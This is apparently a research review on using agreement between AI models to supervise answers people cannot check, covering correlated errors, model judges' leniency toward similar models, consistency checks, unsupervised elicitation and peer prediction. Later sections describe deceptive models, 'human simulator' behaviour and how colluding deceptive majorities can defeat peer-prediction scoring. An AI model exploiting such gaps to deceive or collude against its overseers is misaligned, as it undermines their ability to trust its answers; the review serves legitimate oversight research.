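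Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased. Their similarity measure, CAPA, adjusts for accuracy, so the increase isn't simply due to strong models agreeing on more correct answers. But CAPA also rises when models find the same questions hard. For example, if two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions and fail on the same 30%, always with different wrong answers, their CAPA is 0.38, even though every answer they agree on is correct. If they failed independently instead, their CAPA would be 0, but only 94% of the answers they agreed on would be correct. To judge how far to trust an agreed answer, a supervisor needs to know how often the models give the same wrong answer, which CAPA doesn't measure separately.

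### When the answer key is wrong

Strong models might also appear to share errors when they give the right answer and the answer key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of the key's answers are wrong, that every question has four options, and that the models' real errors are independent and evenly spread across the wrong options. If two models are each actually right 60% of the time, their answers would match on 37% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they would match on 78%. Errors in the key could therefore produce a match rate that is high and rises with accuracy, even if the models share no misconceptions.

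Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, though that figure includes errors of every kind, not only wrong final answers. With an error rate that high, it is reasonable to suspect the answer key when two models give the same unusual number and the key has a different one.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that newer benchmarks had inherited mistakes from the answer keys of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. If the same "shared error" appears on two benchmarks, it may therefore be one wrong answer in the key, counted twice. The audit also found questions with no single best answer, including some with duplicate options.

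All 15 models missed five of the 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, for mixed reasons, even though legal experts had reviewed every question. On two of the five, the correct option was "both" or "none", and models tend to choose a concrete answer instead. One question depended on a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. Another question, which only one model got right, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Only the errors on "both" and "none" clearly reflect a bias that the models share.

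*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether wrong answers in the key explain models' shared errors. The study used Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. An audit of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%. Wrong answers in the key were therefore a minor cause of the shared error in that study, though they could account for a much larger proportion of it on a test that strong models have nearly mastered.

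### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Errors are more likely to cancel in numerical estimates than in multiple-choice answers, because a guess that is too high can offset one that is too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected about 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi questions from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion weights. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too large has an error of +1 and one ten times too small has an error of −1.

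They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which every attempt shares, and the variation from one attempt to the next. Averaging many attempts removes only the variation, and the average error accounted for about 91% of the variance. Combining 30 answers from the same model therefore typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the errors had scattered evenly around the truth.

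Using different models helped a little more. Teams of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of one model. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures the researchers tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model. The models' average errors on a question were strongly correlated, partly because all 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Even after the researchers removed this trend, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.69. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

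Agreement could also rise with little or no gain in accuracy. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced the disagreement within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. The study used small models with extended reasoning turned off, so stronger models may have less shared error.

Forecasting questions avoid the problem of wrong answer keys because events settle the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), and the errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.77.

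This figure is much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters ignore the questions and pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1. Their errors will still have a correlation of 0.75, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. Spiro compares his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if those figures include the same effect. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, this effect appears as a trend, which they removed, so their correlation is easier to trust.

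Spiro's evidence of a shared bias is more convincing. All three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of about 11 points. Human forecasters on Metaculus had roughly half the best model's error score on the same questions, which suggests that the questions weren't simply unpredictable. However, people following the news at the time may have had better information.

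Newer models' errors differ enough that combining their forecasts can improve accuracy. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and weighted each model using past results. The weighted combination was more accurate than any single model on 94 questions whose outcomes were decided after all the models' training data ended. A neural network did no better than a simple weighted formula, so the gain seems to have come from the differences between the models.

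Douven needed 160 earlier questions with known outcomes to find those weights. A supervisor who never finds out the correct answers to their questions can't learn weights from them, and using weights learned on other questions assumes that the models' strengths and weaknesses carry over.

Douven also found that models may have memorized some of the outcomes they were supposed to predict. On the older questions, the large commercial models were 35.8% better than the small ones, but on questions settled after training the gap was only 8.9%. Models trained on the same news report will agree on a correct "forecast", but their agreement is little evidence of how they would do on a question whose answer nobody has written down.

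### Agreement about things that don't exist

In the studies above, either the truth or a shared bias could lead models to the same answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ruled out the truth as a cause by asking models about concepts that another model had invented. One model wrote a four-option question about a made-up concept, such as which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", and chose one option as correct. Another model then answered the question in a new session.

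The 13 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. On questions about things a model had invented, they chose the "correct" option 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The figure rose to 86% when the model writing the question first wrote a paragraph about its invention and based the question on that paragraph, even though the answering model never saw it.

Clues in the wording explain part of this. For questions based on a paragraph, the correct option was often the longest. When the researchers guessed the answers to 340 questions themselves, they were right about 35% of the time on the simple questions and 55% on those based on a paragraph. The models did much better, and Zhou and colleagues found similar results when the models had to answer without options.

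The models had probably learned similar ideas about what a plausible physics concept looks like. Those ideas can lead to the right answer on real questions, since a plausible guess is often correct. But they will lead several models to the same false answer when the truth is implausible. A supervisor who asks the models about something at the edge of knowledge may not be able to tell whether their shared answer is true.

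### When one model marks another

Developers often use one model to judge another's answers, because people can't read them all. A judge that shares an error with the model it is marking will accept that error. Suppose the judge simply compares each answer with its own. The score it gives will then differ from the true score by

share of questions with the same wrong answer − share that only the marked model gets right.

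If Y marked X's ten answers in this way, it would accept eight, although only six are correct. A strong judge will usually overrate a weak model, because the weak model gets few questions right that the judge gets wrong. A model that is better than its judge loses credit for every question that only it gets right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found both effects on HELM, and judges tended to mark models from their own company especially leniently.

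Language models that judge written answers show a similar bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice form of the same questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore not enough to make the marking fair.

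### When a panel is unanimous

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, presents the strongest case for trusting agreement between models. Four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each attempted the same problems once, without seeing one another's work. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and two AIME sets, which test mathematics; GPQA, which tests graduate-level science; and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

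| Test | Majority answer correct | All four agree | Unanimous answer correct | All four share a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

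On every test except GSM8K, where there was little room to improve, a unanimous answer was much more likely to be correct than an ordinary majority answer. The AIME results are striking because the problems were hard for the panel, but the two sets have only 30 problems each, and the models were unanimous on 16 of the 60. Even if unanimous answers were wrong one time in ten, all 16 would be correct nearly a fifth of the time.

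Liu calls the last column the shared-error floor, because no rule based on agreement can detect these errors. His formula for it uses the models' average accuracy *a*, the average correlation ρ between their errors, the number of models *M*, and the chance *q* that a model which errs gives the most popular wrong answer:

floor = *q*^*M* × product of ((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*) for *j* = 0 to *M* − 1, where *k* = 1/ρ − 1

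The product is the chance that every model is wrong, and *q*^*M* is the chance that they then all give the popular wrong answer. For four models that are each right 70% of the time, with *q* at 60%, the floor is about 0.1% if their errors are independent. It rises to 1.6% if ρ is 0.5, because the models are then much more likely to fail on the same question.

Assuming a single popular wrong answer, the formula predicted a floor of 41% for MMLU-Pro, but Liu measured 14.3%. When he allowed for several popular wrong answers, the prediction fell to 15.5%. Across all seven tests, the revised predictions differed from the measured floors by an average of 0.9 percentage points. However, he had to measure *a*, ρ and the popularity of the wrong answers on questions with known answers, so a supervisor can't use the formula on unchecked questions without assuming that the same values apply.

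The floor is a share of all questions, so it can also understate how often a unanimous answer is wrong. On GPQA, the panel shared a wrong answer on 3% of the 198 questions, but it was unanimous on only 26, and six of those 26 answers, or 23%, counted as wrong. On MMLU-Pro, 30% of unanimous answers counted as wrong. Liu describes the floor as near zero on mathematics, but it was higher on OlympiadBench than on GPQA. He also reports no unanimous errors on 530 mathematics problems, but elsewhere gives a floor of 0.4% on MATH-500, whose problems are included in the 530.

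### Why the panel's science scores are so low

A majority score of 37% on GPQA is suspiciously low for models released in 2025 and 2026, since random guessing among four options would give 25%. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists 59.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Liu gives no reason for the low scores, but faulty marking is a likely cause. He says his program compared the letters of the chosen options, yet the answers he quotes from the models are words and numbers. In one of the six unanimous "errors" on GPQA, the models gave the two correct pH values in a sentence, while the answer key listed them with a semicolon. In another, they wrote "1, 2, and 4" where the key had "1, 2, 4". If the program rejected correct answers for differences like these throughout the test, the whole panel would have looked much weaker than it was.

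Without those two cases, 22 of the 26 unanimous answers (85%) are correct. At least one of the remaining four is debatable, because all the models gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole and the key gives the same quantity per gram. The others look more like real shared errors. For example, all four models made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and calculated 2,500 revolutions, where the key has 3,536.

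Strict marking could also hide shared errors, because the program might have counted two models as disagreeing when they gave the same wrong answer in different words. The floors for GPQA and MMLU-Pro could therefore be too high or too low. Liu's mathematics results are more reliable because his program could recognise equal numbers and formulas written in different ways.

### How much separate training helps

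Despite these problems, Liu's comparison of different kinds of panel is useful because he marked all of them with the same program. Repeated answers from one model had an average error correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for models of different sizes from the Qwen family and 0.47 for models from different developers. Separate training reduced the overlap in errors, but much of it remained.

Liu compared panels of different models with repeated answers from the same models, matched for average accuracy. Using different models raised the majority answer's accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points on AIME 2024, but on GPQA and AIME 2025 the effect ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

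The result for programming was clearer and didn't depend on how the models worded their answers. Liu ran the four models' programs on the same inputs and counted them as agreeing if their outputs matched. When all four agreed, the program passed the held-out tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when they split. The 53% figure is rough because the models split on only 17 of the 164 problems.

Liu also used agreement to train models. A model with 1.5 billion weights gained 4.5 points on MATH-500 after training on its own solutions that matched the consensus of three other models. It gained 1.5 points when solutions were selected by its own majority answer, and 5.5 when they were selected by the correct answer. For a model with 7 billion weights, the other models' consensus had no advantage over the model's own majority answer. The gains were 8.5 points with the consensus, 9.0 with the majority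 answer and 10.5 with the correct answer. Each result comes from one training run. All of them are from mathematics, where Liu found few shared errors, so they don't test what happens when the consensus is often wrong.

### Results on newer models

Most of the evidence that similarity rises with ability comes from models that developers have since replaced.

| Study | Models tested | Approximate release dates |
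|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | Examples include Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 2023–2024 |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 | 2023–2024 |
| Goel and colleagues | Judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families | 2024 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mainly 2024 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 15 small and mid-sized open models | 2023–2025 |
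| Douven | 15 models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 2023–2026 |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 2024–2026 |
| Liu | Main panel of four, and a second panel with Claude Opus 4.8 | 2025–2026 |

Liu's second panel contained Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. It chose among 12 answers that Qwen3-235B had written for each problem, and it picked the correct one about as often as the original panel did. The second panel could be right only on problems where at least one of Qwen's answers was correct, so this did not fully test the stronger models' abilities.

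The Colombian law study grouped its models by how often they chose the same option. The four most accurate models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.AI, formed a close group, and Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more often with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But accurate models often agree because they choose the right answer, so this grouping doesn't show that their errors are alike.

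*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated from a standard on 62 tasks. Most models' deviations had an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini, which deviated least, was only 0.12. If the best models generally failed on different tasks, comparing them would catch more errors than the older leaderboards suggest. But this is only one pair of models, and the correlation is about the size of their deviations, not how often they gave the same wrong answer.

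None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra. Goel and colleagues have urged researchers to publish each model's answer to every question alongside its overall score, which would let anyone calculate how often new models give the same wrong answer.

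## Trials of agreement as a check where people cannot judge the answer

Without an answer key, a supervisor can still count how often two models disagree, and that count sets a lower limit on their errors. Suppose two models answer 100 questions that each have one right answer, and they differ on 12. At least one model is wrong on each of those 12, so at least 12 of their 200 answers are wrong, an average error rate of at least 6%.

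In general, let *d* be the share of questions on which the models disagree, *w* the share on which they give different wrong answers, and *c* the share on which they give the same wrong answer. Each disagreement adds one error to the total, or two if both models are wrong, and each common wrong answer adds two. The models' error rates therefore add up to *d* + *w* + 2*c*, and

average error = *d*/2 + *w*/2 + *c*.

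Since *w* and *c* can't be negative, the average error is at least *d*/2. The invented models X and Y disagreed on two of ten questions, were both wrong on one of those, and shared a wrong answer on two others. The formula gives 10% + 5% + 20% = 35%, which is the average of their error rates of 40% and 30%.

Agreement sets no upper limit on the average error. If the models never disagree, *d* and *w* are zero and the average error is *c*. It could be 0% or 100%, and the supervisor would see the same answers either way. To set an upper limit, the supervisor has to assume something about *c*. The average error is then at most *d* + *c*, because *w* can't exceed *d*.

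The lower limit holds only for questions with a single right answer. For example, two chess engines that choose different drawing moves may both be right. People also cannot tell from a disagreement which model is wrong.

### Contradictions within one model

A single model can also disagree with itself. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for sets of questions whose true answers must satisfy a known relation, even if nobody knows the answers, and checked whether a model's answers satisfied it. For example, a team's chance of winning the World Cup can't be higher than its chance of getting through the group stage.

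The first tests used Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Rotating the board doesn't change the game if castling is impossible and there are no pawns, the only pieces with a fixed direction. Both boards should therefore get the same rating, so if Leela gives one +0.6 and the other 0, at least one rating is off by 0.3 or more. The rating should also stay the same after a player makes their only legal move, since that move can't change the result. The table shows how often Leela's ratings differed by more than the stated amount.

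| Ratings compared | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A board without pawns and its rotations and reflections | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the move Leela recommends | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| A position and the same position with colours swapped | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

These failures are rare but can be severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played Leela's own recommended move. Increasing search eightfold reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues used a program to search for contradictions, it found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. Stockfish also gave contradictory evaluations.

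Language models did much worse. On 10.9% of the questions, GPT-4's forecasts for an event and for its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. When it forecast the same quantity for five different years, its answers often changed in impossible ways, such as the 100 metres world record getting slower. Fluri and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail. For 78 of them, the model refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse.

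A contradiction proves an error, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong. A Go program that misjudges an encircled ring of stones will probably misjudge the mirror image in the same way and pass the consistency test. Fluri and colleagues warn that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs".

Consistency might still be a useful sign of accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on questions whose outcomes they knew but the models didn't. They measured inconsistency by how much a gambler could be sure of winning. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a gambler can sell it a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. (The researchers' actual measure uses a more elaborate betting market.)

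They compared this measure with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes. Across ten kinds of check, the correlation was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. Error rates on a test of college-level knowledge correlated with the same scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency was only slightly more informative than general ability. The correlation varied widely between kinds of check and was highest for conditional probabilities, at 0.92 and 0.71. For checks on an event and its opposite, it was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions.

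The researchers then adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Forecasts can be consistent without being accurate, since a forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies several of the rules perfectly. Consistency may therefore help a supervisor compare models that nobody has trained to be consistent, but it becomes a worse guide to accuracy once developers train for it.

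### Looking for knowledge without labels

Some researchers have tried to use consistency to find out what a model knows. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?", added "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and recorded how the model encoded each. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that turns an encoding into a probability that the statement is true. Write *p* for the probability it gives the "Yes" version and *q* for the "No" version. Training minimises the average of

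(*p* + *q* − 1)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for assigning 50% to both. Neither term requires anyone to know the answer. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth satisfies these conditions and that few other features of a model would.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many features unrelated to truth also bring both terms to zero, the best possible score. Any property that some questions have and others lack can do this, such as containing the letter z. A probe could give *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 to every question with a z, and *p* = 0 and *q* = 1 to every question without one.

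The proof shows that such probes are possible, not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They used prompts that asked a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two similar methods had classified the original reviews well, but on the altered prompts their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and they often sorted the reviews by the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes' answers tended to match hers. This is close to the behavior of the human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe.

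*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) added a stronger condition. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. Suppose a model has to label a thousand sums as true or false. If the labels follow correctness, the model can predict any one of them from the other 999, which it couldn't do if they were random. The method also penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as true.

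The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It keeps a change that improves the overall score and sometimes keeps one that doesn't, which helps it recover from a bad start. The researchers then trained the model on the finished labels. The table compares its accuracy on new questions with the results of training on reference labels and of CCS.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM | CCS |
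|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer, on a topic with common misconceptions, true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not reported |

The last task is the closest to the position of a supervisor who cannot judge the answer, because five people who tried it were right only 60% of the time. Their labels would have been poor training data, yet the model reached about 80% without any human labels. The result for misconceptions is also encouraging, since the model's labels could have matched what most people believe instead of the truth.

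Wen and colleagues then used ICM's labels to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average, it scored about as well as a version trained with human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. A reward model built on Claude 4 Opus gave the scores, however, and model judges can give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

ICM can find only concepts that already stand out in the model. In one test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects good poetry with that word. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. It defines coherence as the probability that the pre-trained model assigns to a set of answers, so the method's success depends on how well pre-training captured the subject.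 Two models that learned from the same web pages could assign high probability to the same false set of answers.

Another result from Wen and colleagues suggests that ICM's remaining errors aren't random. They made a second set of equally accurate labels with randomly scattered errors, and models did worse with it. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, ICM's mistakes also follow that understanding, and a similar model could easily share them.

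### When something stands out more than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argued in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests had been too easy. In standard datasets, truth tends to be the most obvious difference between statements, true and false statements are equally common, and every question has an answer. The researchers removed each of these advantages in turn. They didn't test ICM itself, but they included a related method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

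When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. This suggests that the loss depends on how much a feature stands out to the model. On political statements, nearly all the methods sorted claims by whether they leaned left or right, even when the prompt asked whether they were true.

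The researchers also mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions, which have no agreed answer. The methods gave the opinions about as much confidence as the solutions. A supervisor who asks a badly posed question could therefore get a confident answer and no warning about the problem.

A natural remedy is to have many probes vote. Canavan and colleagues built groups of up to 256 probes, giving each a positive or negative weight according to whether it agreed with the rest. This helped against some distractions, but not reliably. If the most obvious feature is political leaning, most of the probes may detect that, and then their combined vote will too. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes an earlier repair, which groups similar encodings and removes what each group has in common. Canavan and colleagues tried it on some of their data and found no reason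 to change their conclusions.

They also warn that these methods can fail without anyone noticing until harm is done, because people would want to use them where nobody has the answers.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction rewards a model for giving an answer that makes other models' answers easier to predict, rather than for agreeing with them. Like the rule that selects the surprisingly popular answer, it assumes that those who know the right answer are better at predicting what others will say.

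Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this idea to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert although it may be very weak, estimates how probable the second model's answer is before and after reading the first model's. The first model's score is

log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading).

If the probability rises from 10% to 40%, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. If it falls from 10% to 5%, the score is about −0.69.

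Qiu and colleagues adapted a proof that no model can expect to gain by being the only one to misreport its answer, if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. They extended it to models with different starting beliefs, provided there are enough models and they are varied. But an honest answer in these proofs is whatever the model would privately give, whether or not it is true. Peer prediction is therefore a defence against deception more than against shared error, because models that all honestly hold the same misconception have no reason under these proofs to report anything else.

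The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores and recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million weights. In a separate test, ordinary model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

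The scores were much less reliable as a guide to accuracy, and the reliability depended on the subject.

| Subject | Correlation between peer prediction score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

On general knowledge questions, higher scores went with lower accuracy. Popular misconceptions could explain this, because an answer that contains a misconception makes other models' versions of the same misconception easier to predict, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test this.

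The results also depend on how many models in the group are deceptive. In one test with four models, the scores favoured honest answers when one model was deceptive, but favoured deception when two or three were. A weaker expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues leave open how to stop models from colluding.

### Proofs and events

A computer can check a formal proof regardless of how many models agree with it. This is useful, but it doesn't yet cover many of the results that models produce. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel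 mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Counting the three as separate successes would therefore have meant counting the same mistake three times.

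Asking another model about a proof is a poor substitute for checking it in Lean. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the results and got the answer that it was a serious hallucination, according to 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). If the manuscript presents a proof as valid and GPT-5.6 Sol rejects it, at least one of the two models is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

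Researchers could use Lean to measure how often models' agreed answers are right on questions that people could not answer at the time. They could ask several models whether each of a thousand open conjectures is true, store the answers, and compare them with any proofs or disproofs that Lean later checks. The sample would be biased, however, because it would include only conjectures that someone had settled. Shared errors might be most likely on the conjectures that nobody can prove or disprove.

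Forecasts work similarly, except that the answers come from later events. If researchers record the forecasts beforehand, the outcomes cannot have been in any model's training data, and people don't need to be good forecasters to score them. Paleka and colleagues published 900 questions that will resolve by 2028, along with 3,000 consistency checks. A researcher could collect several models' forecasts on these questions now and count their shared errors once the questions resolve.

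One outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast is accurate, because something with a 10% chance will sometimes happen, so researchers need many forecasts on which the models agree. Suppose two models both give each of 200 events a 90% chance, and only 140 happen. If the events are unrelated, accurate forecasts would almost never miss that often, so the models very likely share an error. But a single war or financial crisis can decide dozens of the questions, in which case the 200 events provide much less evidence than they seem to. Some answers would also come too late to be useful.

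### Extrapolating from questions that have answers

A supervisor could use these checks to estimate *c*, the share of questions on which the models share a wrong answer, and so fill the gap that agreement leaves. The procedure would have five steps:

1. Collect questions whose answers come from proofs, events, experiments or exhaustive calculation, and that the models can't have seen in training.
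2. Rank them by difficulty, using a measure that also works for questions without answers, such as an estimate of how long an expert would need. The models' own accuracy won't do, because nobody knows it for the unanswered questions.
3. Divide the questions into bands of rising difficulty. In each band, count how many of the models' agreed answers are wrong.
4. Fit a curve to the easier bands and use it to predict the next one before looking at the results.
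5. If the predictions are good, extend the curve to the questions nobody can check.

Here is an invented example with two models.

| Expert time needed | Agreed answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 10 hours | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| 100 hours | 200 | 16 | 8% |

The share of agreed answers that are wrong doubles with each step, so the curve predicts 16% at 1,000 hours. Suppose the models disagree on 12% of the unanswered questions at that level (*d*). They agree on the other 88%, and if 16% of those answers are wrong, *c* is about 14%. The average error must then lie between *d*/2 + *c* and *d* + *c*, or about 20% to 26%. The disagreement alone would guarantee only an average error of at least 6%.

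The estimate is uncertain even in this simple example. A second curve, on which the share rises by 2 points, then 4, then 6, also fits the three bands exactly. It predicts 14% at 1,000 hours, close to the first curve's 16%, but 22% at 10,000 hours, where the first curve predicts 32%. The counts are also small. With 16 errors in 200 answers, the true rate in the hardest band could easily be anywhere from 5% to 13%. A band with no errors may still have a true rate well above zero, since 60 agreed answers would all be right about 5% of the time if the true rate were 5%.

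More data would help with both problems, but not with the method's assumptions. The extrapolation assumes that models are no more likely to share an error on a question nobody can check than on an equally difficult question that people can check. It also assumes that the curve continues smoothly beyond the hardest question with a known answer.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Training may have corrected errors on checkable questions but left similar errors on others. The difficulty measure may also miss whatever causes the errors. Superhuman Go programs have misjudged encircled groups, which aren't hard for an amateur to judge. A ranking by human effort would have placed these positions among the easy ones, where the programs seemed safest.

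Human simulators are the worst case. Two of them would share almost no errors in any band the supervisor could measure, because people can judge those answers well, and then their rate of shared errors would jump at the first question that people get wrong. Including answers from proofs and later events, which don't depend on anyone's judgement, would make the jump easier to detect.

Canavan and colleagues provide some evidence that lessons from easy questions carry over better in some models than in others. They trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones. With the larger of two Llama models, the probe ranked a safe command above a malicious one 87% of the time. With the smaller, it did so 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

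The supervisor can test part of the assumption by treating the answers to one kind of question as unknown. For instance, they could fit the curve to mathematics alone, use it to predict the rate of shared errors in forecasts of similar difficulty, and check the prediction after the events. If the predicted rate is far too low, the curve doesn't carry over even between two kinds of question that people can eventually check, so there is little reason to trust it on a kind that they can't.
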